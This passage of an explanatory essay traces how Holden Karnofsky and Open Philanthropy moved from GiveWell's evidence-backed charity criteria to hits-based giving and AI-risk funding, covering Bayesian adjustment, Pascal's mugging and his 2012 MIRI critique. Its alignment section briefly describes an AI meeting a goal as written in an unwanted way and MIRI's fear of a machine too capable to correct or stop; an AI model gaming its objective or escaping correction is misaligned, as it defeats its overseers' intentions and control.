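# Hits-based giving and Open Philanthropy's change of evidence standards for AI risk

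## GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and the question of evidence

In hits-based giving, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few very large successes to more than make up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky made the case for it in 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That year he also explained publicly why he had come to take seriously the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, after years of doubting the case for working on it.

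Karnofsky had become known for co-founding GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends only a handful of charities, each with strong evidence behind it. That approach looks very different from the one he argued for in 2016, so his arguments raised the question of whether he had applied his old evidence standard to harder problems or dropped it. An evidence standard here means what a funder needs to see before it gives money, and whom that evidence has to convince.

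### What GiveWell asked of a charity

GiveWell began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. The friends asked private foundations what they had learned, but the foundations refused to share it, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. In 2007 two of the friends, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former coworkers to do the research full-time.

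Charity raters at the time mostly compared overhead, the share of a budget spent on administration. Karnofsky thought this figure was close to irrelevant, as he explained in a New York Times interview (Ezra Klein, *Transcript*, 2021). A charity that pays more for talented staff may help more people per dollar even as its overhead goes up.

GiveWell looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable". Proven meant strong evidence that the charity's work helps people, cost-effective meant that it helps a lot of them per dollar, and scalable meant that more money would help more people. A charity with a past success but no use for new funds would not qualify. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) added transparency, which required a charity to share enough detail for GiveWell to judge it on the other criteria. GiveWell wrote for the "individual, casual" donor with no expertise. Someone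 giving $100 isn't going to interview the staff or read the trials, so the case for a charity had to be strong enough to rely on without doing either.

Malaria nets fit these criteria about as well as anything does. A net treated with insecticide hangs over a bed and kills or repels the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Researchers have tested nets in randomised trials, which give nets to communities chosen by lot and compare the results with those in communities that don't receive them. The pooled estimate from these trials is a 45% reduction in malaria cases. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets for national campaigns, also documented its shipments and handovers and later surveyed households to see whether people still used the nets.

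The arithmetic is worth following once, because so much of the later argument concerns what can stand in for it. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) works through the case of Uganda:

- A grant of $1 million puts about 45,000 children under five beneath a net, at roughly $22 a child.
- Each net protects for about two years, which makes some 90,000 child-years of protection.
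- Without nets, malaria and its indirect effects would kill about 0.64% of these children a year, or some 575 over the period.
- Nets cut that mortality by about 51%, averting a little over 290 deaths, at about $3,400 each.

Further adjustments bring the final figure to about $5,000. The largest reduction, 32%, allows for money that other funders might have spent on the same nets. The figure ranges from $3,000 to $8,000 across the places where GiveWell supports campaigns.

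Some of this rests on judgement. GiveWell assumes, for instance, that malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths for every death the records attribute to it, and it describes that number as highly uncertain. It also concedes that it has paid less attention to checking its past predictions against what happened. In 2012 it placed only limited weight on such cost estimates. "Proven" therefore meant that the central claim, that nets prevent malaria, rested on repeated experiments that anyone could look up, not that no judgement was involved.

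### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

GiveWell itself found these criteria confining early on. Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, named two constraints on its research. It had declared in advance which fields it would search, and it could not tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so it could consider only charities able to use almost any sum. GiveWell Labs, which he launched that September, would consider any project in any field. It received about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million, which donors had pledged before anyone knew what the money would fund.

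Another motive was to serve larger donors. Karnofsky wrote in *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011) that they supplied most of the money GiveWell influenced, and that people giving more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects. The existing recommendations did not suit them. GiveWell's intended audience was therefore already shifting five years before the argument for hits-based giving appeared.

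Tuna and Moskovitz were donors of this kind, on a much larger scale. Tuna had quit her job as a journalist in 2010 to work on giving away most of the couple's wealth, and the two were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces GiveWell Labs to a meeting between the couple and GiveWell in 2011. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — General Support* records a first grant of $50,000 to GiveWell that December and the announcement of a partnership in June 2012.

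In August 2014 the partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. At first it was only a brand, and its staff still worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures. But in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) already described it as "evolving into something extremely different" from the search for evidence-backed charities.

The legal separation took effect on 1 June 2017. One reason Karnofsky (2017) gave in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* was that the association with GiveWell had misled some people about what Open Philanthropy required of the groups it funded. Another was that Open Philanthropy did "significantly more debatable work", and he did not want that work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The new body was a limited liability company, so it could recommend investments and political contributions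 as well as charitable grants.

Karnofsky continued to run Open Philanthropy, later sharing the job with Alexander Berger. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, which announced Berger's promotion, Karnofsky described how the two already divided the work. Berger led most of the work aimed at "verifiable impact within our lifetimes", while Karnofsky increasingly took on the causes meant to affect the very long-run future, including AI risk.

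Karnofsky gave up his part in running Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and left on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as Berger announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024). In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the AI company whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025) that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

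Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its growing work for donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. It says it has granted more than $5 billion since 2014. More than $580 million had gone to AI safety by the time of the renaming, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025).

Whatever happened to the evidence standard in 2016, charities that met the original one continued to receive funding. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million jointly with GiveWell, for some 90 million malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths.

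### Expected value and the choice of a cause

Nets and AI research can sit in one portfolio partly because a single calculation can, in principle, cover both. The expected value of a grant is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

expected value = (probability₁ × value₁) + (probability₂ × value₂) + …

Suppose one grant will certainly save 150 lives, while another has a one in ten chance of saving 2,000 and will otherwise save nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.1 × 2,000, or 200 lives. A funder who chooses by expected value will pick the second grant, knowing that it will probably save nobody.

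The arithmetic is easy, but the "one chance in ten" is hard to estimate. Trials and surveys supply most of the numbers for malaria nets, but when a project is meant to prevent an event that has never happened, somebody has to judge the probability, and two careful people's estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand.

Open Philanthropy did not usually try to run the full calculation when it chose what to work on. It compared causes, meaning whole fields such as pandemic preparedness or farm animal welfare, on three criteria, which Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* sets out:

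- **Importance:** how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, which can include the odds of a global catastrophe.
- **Neglectedness:** how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large philanthropists.
- **Tractability:** whether there are clear ways for a funder to contribute to significant progress.

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness in areas where a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. This keeps GiveWell's goal of doing the most good per dollar, but none of the three criteria corresponds to GiveWell's requirement that a program be "proven". A field can score well on all three before anyone has shown that any particular project in it works.

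Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, after the organisation changed its name, that it had come to rely more on importance and neglectedness than on tractability, because it had seen surprising progress on problems it first thought intractable. For goals such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less informative and relies more on qualitative comparison.

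To choose between causes as different as bed nets and AI, Open Philanthropy used worldview diversification, which meant dividing its budget among several moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving everything to the one that scored highest. Karnofsky told Klein that he did not want an organisation that staked all its money on one framework.

### Effective altruists, rationalists and MIRI

Most of the people in this debate came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then do it. A small group of philosophers and charity workers at Oxford coined the term in 2011, four years after GiveWell opened. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022) quotes a widely endorsed definition by William MacAskill, one of the group, that begins with "using evidence and reason". In its global health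 work, the movement emphasised evidence. Development economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee had used randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes worked, and GiveWell could turn such results into advice for donors.

The rationalists gathered in the 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and above all around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. They wanted to think more clearly, for example by assigning probabilities to their beliefs and revising them as new information came in. Many of them worried about machines more intelligent than people. No such machine existed to run a trial on, so they argued from general claims about intelligence, goals and computers to conclusions about what such a machine would do.

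The two groups were never cleanly divided, since they share many members and many effective altruists came to worry about AI. Klein observed that effective altruists tend to end up at one of two extremes, bed nets or "killer artificial intelligence", and that nobody represented both impulses better than Karnofsky.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) belonged to the rationalist side. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI was the first group to press the AI risk argument on Karnofsky. He answered in May 2012 with a long critique on LessWrong, which became the most-upvoted article in the site's history, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*.

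MIRI's central concern was value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A designer has to express a goal in a form a machine can act on, and the machine may meet the goal as written in a way nobody wanted. A cleaning robot told to leave no visible mess can succeed by pushing everything under the sofa. This is a nuisance in a robot, but MIRI feared the same failure in a system too capable for anyone to correct.

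*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) points out that "alignment" may refer to people's goals, their interests, their values or the preferences their behaviour reveals, and that these can conflict. A funder asking whether alignment research has succeeded therefore has no measure as clear as a count of malaria cases.

Open Philanthropy also has to decide whose claims to trust, whereas GiveWell designed its criteria so that donors would not need to rely on trust or reputation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found that the AI safety community is closely knit and relies heavily on both.

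### Three readings of the 2016 revision

Berger holds that nothing essential was lost. He says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the aim from the start was to take GiveWell's concern with cost-effectiveness "beyond the areas that already had a lot of evidence". On this view, trials were always a means of finding out where money does the most good. Where trials are impossible, a funder should use the best information available, because insisting on proof would mean ignoring some of the largest problems.

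Critics reply that the revision gave up evidence-based giving but kept its vocabulary. They can cite Karnofsky, who wrote in 2017 that Open Philanthropy had dropped GiveWell's emphasis on evidence-backed organisations and was comfortable with "debatable judgment calls". If a funder can substitute its own probability estimate for a trial, outsiders have no independent way to tell a good bet from a bad one, and the funder may not have one either.

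A third group rejects the standard that both of these positions start from. They think GiveWell was always wrong to demand proof, because doing so favoured problems that are easy to measure. Klein put a version of this to Karnofsky, using the joke about the man who looks for his keys only under the lamppost and pointing out that nobody can run a randomised trial on averting a war. Karnofsky answered that a new organisation does well to start where the light is. This group sees the 2016 change as a late correction rather than an extension or a betrayal of the earlier standard, and asks why it took him so long.

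## The earlier standard and why it ruled out AI risk

Karnofsky first met people who worried about AI risk in 2007, and he did not think the worry absurd. In 2016 he recalled, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that he had found the subject fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI seemed possible in principle, and that nobody had a reason to assume its goals would match human values. GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he wrote in the same post that he didn't see MIRI as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

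He could hold both views because his standard applied to grants, not to topics. However large a problem was, a donor needed more than a plausible argument to believe that a particular group would help solve it. In a series of posts between 2011 and 2014, he explained why such an argument was not enough, even when it implied a huge benefit.

### Why a big number is not enough

Some donors thought GiveWell was too reluctant to use numerical estimates. They estimated an expected value for each charity, guessing where they had no data, and gave to the one with the highest. They reasoned that a rough guess is as likely to be too low as too high, so its midpoint is still the best figure available. Karnofsky called this approach "explicit expected value" and argued against it in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

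Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Under the explicit method, you should walk away and donate the money, because two lives are more than one and the method doesn't discount wild guesses. Charities would also have no reason to be open with donors who chose this way, since they could announce that they worked on the most promising programme without disclosing how well they ran it.

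William MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, argued in 2010 that a donor could back the charity Deworm the World without knowing what a quarter of its budget achieved. A published estimate put the cost of treating children for parasitic worms at $3.40 per year of healthy life. If the charity wasted 26% of its money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent. The weakness of this argument was its reliance on the $3.40 estimate. In November 2011, Karnofsky reported in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* that GiveWell had since found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates.

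His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, despite its lower average. A beer-rating site he cited applies the same reasoning by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site-wide average of 3.66. Under that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

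### The Bayesian adjustment

For charities there is no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out a more general version.

Suppose that, in a donor's experience, grants do m units of good on average, with a standard deviation of s. This is the donor's prior, or belief before hearing about any particular grant. Someone then estimates that one grant will do X units of good. The estimate is the true value plus an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of e. Assume that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

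Bayes's rule combines the two. For each possible true value v, multiply its prior probability by the probability of seeing the estimate X if v were true. The result is proportional to

exp[−(v − m)²/2s² − (X − v)²/2e²]

This is another bell curve, so its average lies at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

(v − m)/s² = (X − v)/e²

Solving for v gives the value the donor should now expect:

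adjusted value = (m/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The donor takes an average of the prior and the estimate, giving each a weight of one over its variance. Put another way, the donor moves from m towards X by a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the distance. Take a prior with m = 1 and s = 1, and an estimate of X = 100:

| Error in the estimate (e) | Fraction of the distance moved | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
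| 1 | 1/2 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 1/101 | about 1.98 |
| 100 | 1/10,001 | about 1.01 |

All three donors heard the same claim, that this grant is a hundred times better than average. When the estimate's error is 100, the claim should barely change the donor's expectations. An estimator that imprecise will often produce a figure of 100 for an ordinary grant, while a grant that really did 100 units of good would lie 99 standard deviations above what the donor expected, so the high figure is far more likely to be due to chance error in the estimate.

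So it doesn't help that the estimate is unbiased. The errors average out over all grants, but a donor who picks the highest estimates is also selecting for overestimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, compared this in a comment to IQ tests, where someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on the next.

Donors who suspect that an estimate is too optimistic often cut it by some round percentage. If a grant is estimated to be 100 times as good as average, a 90% cut still leaves it at 10 times, when the right answer may be 1.98 or 1.01. Karnofsky objected that such cuts look cautious but bear no relation to how weak the estimate is or how far it is from experience. *error adjusted expected value* (2011), a philosophy blog post, applies the point to predictions of disaster, arguing that a guess at the chance that some future technology will destroy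 the world should count for less than a well-established chance of the same size that an asteroid will hit the Earth.

The formula works poorly in the top row of the table, though. The adjusted value of 50.5 is 49.5 standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so it averages two beliefs that cannot both be right. Yudkowsky objected to charts of this kind in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He wrote that anyone whose evidence lands so far outside the prior should admit to being confused instead of averaging.

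Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, found the same flaw in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, where Karnofsky later used this weighting to combine competing models of the same decision. Suppose one model predicts 1,000 units with an error of 10, and another predicts 10,000 with an error of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is almost impossible under the second model. A donor who thought each model equally likely to be right would expect 5,500.

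Neither objection applies to the lower rows, where the estimate is poor, and those were the cases Karnofsky had in mind. He also did not want donors to run the formula on real charities, because they could rarely put numbers on the prior or the error. He trusted his intuitions more than the framework and used it to explain some habits he already had. He wanted more evidence when someone asked more of him, and he gave extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported.

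### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had invented a case that shows what happens without any such adjustment. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people. You think the threat is almost certainly empty. But however low you set its probability, the stranger can name enough victims that paying has the higher expected value. A Pascal's mugging is any argument of this form, in which a tiny, unsupported probability of an enormous benefit is supposed to settle a decision.

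It is hard to lower the probability enough to offset the stakes. A common way to assign probabilities in advance is to favour simple hypotheses, and a number too large to imagine can be written in a few symbols. The stakes in a story can therefore grow much faster than its complexity, and so faster than its probability falls. Yudkowsky ended *Pascal's Mugging* by saying he had no satisfactory solution and inviting philosophers to find one.

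Karnofsky thought the Bayesian adjustment took care of it. Set the prior at m = 0 and s = 1, and suppose that the error in the mugger's claim is as large as the claim itself, so that e = X. The formula reduces to

adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above X = 1, larger threats count for less. A donor who simply assumes a 99.99% chance that the mugger is lying would value a claim of one million at 100 units, while the formula values it at about a millionth of a unit.

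The result depends heavily on letting the error grow in proportion to the claim. If the error e stayed the same regardless of the claim, the adjusted value would be X/(1 + e²), which rises without limit, so a large enough claim would justify paying the mugger. Ord doubted that the error should grow so fast and suggested the square root of X as one alternative, which gives an adjusted value of X/(X + 1). This rises towards 1 as X grows and never falls.

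Karnofsky defended his assumption by pointing to how back-of-the-envelope estimates go wrong. He argued that, whatever the estimate, there is about the same chance that the whole calculation is worthless and the charity is merely average. If he had calculated that malaria nets saved a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake. His argument seems right for calculations that combine guesses, but less clearly right for a claim such as the harm done by an asteroid strike, where the stakes are huge but well understood.

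Doubting too much is also dangerous. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagined someone who assigns an extremely small probability to any claim of enormous impact. If a mugger made such a claim, this person would have to keep disbelieving him even after seeing him work magic.

MIRI did not rest its case on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote in his LessWrong comment that he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop using such arguments, because anyone who could not argue for "a medium probability of a large impact" shouldn't bother. He thought multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny chance was a way of shutting down debate. He also thought the world should be spending at least $10 million a year on safe AI, because he considered it very likely that smarter-than-human machines would have an extremely large impact.

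Most of the MIRI supporters Karnofsky met told him its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. For some years he took this to be his main disagreement with them.

### How wide the prior should be

The bell curve drew the most criticism, because a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. About one charity in 30,000 would lie more than four standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one in 700 billion more than seven. Carl Shulman, an effective altruist who had discussed AI risk with Karnofsky since GiveWell's early days, pointed out that no conceivable evidence could convince a donor with this prior that a charity was 100 times as good as one in the top tenth, so the donor would have to conclude that the records of smallpox vaccination were a hoax.

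Shulman extended the argument to the search for dangerous asteroids. For a few million dollars a year, astronomers had found 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs and checked their paths. If humanity goes on to have a long and populous future, that money did an astronomical amount of good. But the prior rules out doing that much good, so a donor could deduce without any investigation that humanity has no such future, which is absurd.

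Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal (bell-curve) prior over lives saved. He had used one to keep the mathematics simple, and he thought a log-normal prior quite defensible. A log-normal prior applies the bell curve to the logarithm of value, so each step up the scale multiplies the good done by ten instead of adding one unit. This prior is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme successes are rare but far less rare than under a normal prior.

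The same formula works on the logarithms. Suppose the median grant does 1 unit of good and one standard deviation is a factor of ten. About one grant in 44 then does more than 100 times as much as the median. Let the estimate be 100 again:

| Typical error in the estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 10 | 10 | about 38 |
| a factor of 100 | about 2.5 | about 21 |
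| a factor of 1,000 | about 1.6 | about 17 |
| no estimate at all | 1 | about 14 |

A poor estimate still adds little to what the donor believed beforehand, but the starting point has changed. The typical grant does only 1 unit of good, but a few enormous successes raise the average to 14, so a donor who knows nothing about a grant already expects 14 units from it. A donor who wants to maximise expected value has to care about that average. Ord warned against valuing the logarithm of lives saved for its own sake, since that would make saving 100 lives and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 equally good. Karnofsky replied that his model did not imply this.

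Ord thought that even the log-normal curve gave too little probability to very large impacts, given smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. Shulman thought his asteroid argument also counted against that curve. Karnofsky answered that the exact curve mattered less than whether the probability of doing at least X units of good falls faster than X rises. If a claim of ten times the impact is less than a tenth as likely, larger claims contribute less and less to the expected value. If it is more than a tenth as likely, the largest claims dominate, and the problem in Pascal's Mugging returns. He believed that any reasonable prior with the first property would support his conclusions, but he conceded that he had not proved it.

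Beckstead and Karnofsky disagreed about extinction risk mainly because they disagreed about which past cases a donor should learn from. Beckstead accepted Karnofsky's prior for health charities in poor countries but saw no reason to apply it to reducing the risk of extinction, where even a very small effect would have astronomical value and should not be shocking. Karnofsky compared such work with all giving opportunities. He wrote that many rough calculations had shown enormous value and few had proved right, so he would heavily discount even a claim to have a 1% chance of saving the world.

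Past disappointments are a good reason to distrust calculations in general, but they contain little information about AI. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replied at length to Karnofsky's two posts in 2013, and Karnofsky said he had always agreed with its title. He thought a chance of a vast gain neither disqualified a charity nor made it a good one.

### Checking a claim from several sides

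A charity whose first estimate looks too good to be true can still earn a donor's confidence. Karnofsky's method, as he set it out in the November post for GiveWell, was to look for other ways of checking the claim. Suppose a donor has K separate estimates, each equal to X and each with an error of X. If the errors are independent, averaging shrinks the combined error to X/√K, and the adjusted value becomes

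KX / (X² + K)

If a single estimate puts a charity's value at 10, a donor can expect a value of about 0.1. If ten independent estimates agree on 10, the expected value rises to about 0.9, and with a hundred it rises to 5. When information is this poor, a donor gains more from finding another independent check than from finding a charity that promises more.

The checks have to be independent, and two cost-effectiveness calculations seldom are, because they tend to share data and assumptions. Karnofsky preferred to test a charity's story against whatever he could observe, and he compared the work to investigative journalism. For malaria nets, national death rates, trials or household surveys might have contradicted the charity's account.

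### The 2012 case against funding MIRI

GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate MIRI, and after launching GiveWell Labs, it could no longer say that AI fell outside its scope. Karnofsky answered these readers in his May 2012 critique on LessWrong. He explained that he was presenting GiveWell's conclusion but his own arguments for it.

In his summary, MIRI reasoned that within 20 to 100 years somebody may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people. It would probably pursue some goal, and people would be unable to stop it. Most possible goals would lead to disaster, so researchers should work out in advance how to specify a safe goal, which MIRI called a "Friendly" one.

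Karnofsky did not believe that anyone could do this safely on paper. Even if MIRI wrote what it took to be an airtight proof that its machine was safe, and 100 of the most capable people in the world checked it, he put the chance that switching the machine on would cause a catastrophe at over 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, in which people repeatedly try something, measure the result and adjust. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, that cryptographers have worked on security proofs for decades and still discover that a proof contains an error or uses the wrong definition of security. Cryptographers can learn from such failures, but there might be no second attempt after someone switches on an all-powerful machine.

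Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build tools than agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the answer and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software worked this way and that programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action. People could even use a very intelligent tool to study how to build a safe agent, which would make MIRI's earlier theorising unnecessary. He also thought MIRI might be increasing the danger by concentrating on agents.

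He considered the objection that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that such developers would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply MIRI's theory, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

His third objection was that MIRI's scenario depended on too many things going a particular way. It seemed to require a sudden jump to general intelligence, but specialised programs might transform the world first and make existing theories obsolete. He compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

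These 90% figures rest on argument alone, as MIRI's claims did, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. But a funder can decline to give without proving that a charity will fail. He also left many people's first doubts out of his main case, such as whether such machines were coming soon or would be so powerful. He wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found MIRI's scenario likely enough to justify investment.

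The rest of the critique was about MIRI as an organisation. Because MIRI's work had no successful precedent, Karnofsky thought he had to judge the people doing it, and he looked for signs that outsiders could verify.

Karnofsky found few endorsements of MIRI from relevant experts. Two well-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly backed its specific views as far as he could tell. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, quoted a Google researcher urging AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, but one remark at a conference was much less than Karnofsky wanted. In his recollections for Open Philanthropy, he called the lack of endorsements the most important fact he had about MIRI. He took this to mean that experts knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them, and he guessed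 that one of these counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents. His inference works only if the experts had considered the question, and he later decided that they mostly had not.

MIRI's accomplishments did not reassure him either. Its staff believed they had unusual insight into rational thinking and thought they might build general AI themselves, well before anyone else. Karnofsky expected people with such abilities to have achievements such as a successful business, a major prize or a clear technical innovation. Karnofsky's (2011) notes from interviewing MIRI's staff record a plan for an expert panel on subjects such as diet and nutrition, which had no obvious connection to AI. MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

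His biggest concern about the thin record was that MIRI seemed to avoid tests it might fail. Its published goals were either trivial, like a new website, or vague, like writing more papers. He suggested that it develop harmless inventions that other people would recognise as useful and ideally pay for, or win over experts who didn't already agree with it. Either would have been an independent check on a claim that nobody could test directly.

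Karnofsky also rejected the argument that MIRI deserved money if there was even a small chance it was right. He called this a Pascal's mugging and noted that MIRI's leading figures rejected it too. MIRI therefore had to show that it had a respectable probability of success, and Karnofsky thought it had not done so. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, told him before publication that the complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not yet answered clearly.

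Karnofsky advised donors not to give to MIRI but to save their money for reducing the risk of human extinction. He considered this a promising field for philanthropy and planned to investigate it. In the meantime, donors who cared about it could put money into a fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for a better organisation to appear.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Two years later, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky explained in general terms how he had been making such decisions. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each one and accepts whatever conclusion follows. MIRI's argument has this form. In cluster thinking, a person considers which choice is favoured by each of several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar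 projects. They then weigh all the perspectives together, limiting the influence of each according to its reliability.

He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each. She halves the vaccination figure twice, once in case the evidence is too optimistic and once in case the charity is incompetent. She cuts the space figure by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination and another 95% because vaccination charities have a better record, which leaves 1/8,000 of the original. Space colonisation still comes out ahead if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccination figure, which it easily could be when trillions of future lives are counted.

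A cluster thinker counts that result as one weak point in favour of the space charity. More reliable evidence, such as expert opinion, past record and the quality of the organisation, all favours vaccination, so a cluster thinker chooses vaccination. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

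Karnofsky's main reason for capping the weight was that a long argument can fail at a step nobody noticed. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions for it to be worth having one's body frozen after death, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. Multiplying these gives an overall chance between 0.1% and 11%. If the true probability of one condition is one in 100,000, that estimate is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky added that good forecasters combine several models and grow suspicious when one differs wildly from the rest. He also imagined a drunk person who has reasoned his way to jumping from a height. That person is better off distrusting any unusual conclusion than recalculating, because he would be checking the argument with the same impaired judgement.

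The cap has a drawback, which Robert Wiblin, another effective altruist, illustrated with the space charity. Suppose the charity already gets top marks for scale but loses overall, and astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. Its marks for scale can't rise, so it loses by the same margin as before. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often than sequence thinking, but that it makes its mistakes when the stakes are highest. Beckstead likewise thought that a slight risk of a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh any number of solid but trivial considerations, such as good manners. Karnofsky replied that ignoring the astronomers' discovery might be perfectly rational, and that both styles only approximate ideal reasoning.

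Helen Toner raised a different problem. A person with many loosely held reasons can produce another whenever one is defeated, and from outside this looks just like rationalisation. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other. He was willing to tell someone that he saw no flaw in an argument but was giving it little weight anyway. He said that people could change his mind, as those who disagreed with him about MIRI would have needed to, by making the argument less uncertain, for example by justifying a probability more carefully or by reaching the same conclusion through a different line of reasoning.

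He did not want people to give up sequence thinking, and he thought the world needed more of it. New ideas tend to come from following an argument past the point where people conventionally stop. He admitted that he had sometimes dismissed such arguments too quickly, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he had not realised how much work lay behind them. He thought it could make sense to support an organisation whose central idea was probably wrong, if it was good at testing and improving its ideas and the money did not crowd out a better bet. He wrote that GiveWell had begun as such a bet.

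## The 2016 argument for accepting a high chance of failure

Two years later, Karnofsky turned this tolerance for ideas that are probably wrong into a grantmaking policy. In *Hits-based giving*, which Open Philanthropy published on 4 April 2016, he wrote that the organization would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He also suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of all the good philanthropy does.

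A funder who chooses grants by expected value will be willing to fund long shots. The suspicion is a separate claim about the world, and a funder who rejected it could still be willing to fund long shots but find that few are worth the money.

### A tie between certainty and a gamble

Karnofsky compared two hypothetical $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so he considered them equally promising.

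This is risk neutrality. A cautious funder would choose to prevent 500 deaths for certain even over a 10% chance of preventing 5,500, and a funder who enjoyed risk would take a 10% chance of preventing only 4,500. The case for neutrality is better in charity than in personal finance. People have good reason to be cautious with their own money, since a second million changes a life less than the first, but the 5,000th death prevented matters as much as the first, at least to the person who would have died.

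At a public event the following year, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would happily make the riskiest grant if it was the best one. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), he added that, all else equal, it is better for work to be measurable and likely to succeed.

Getting from a tie to a preference for long shots takes several further premises:

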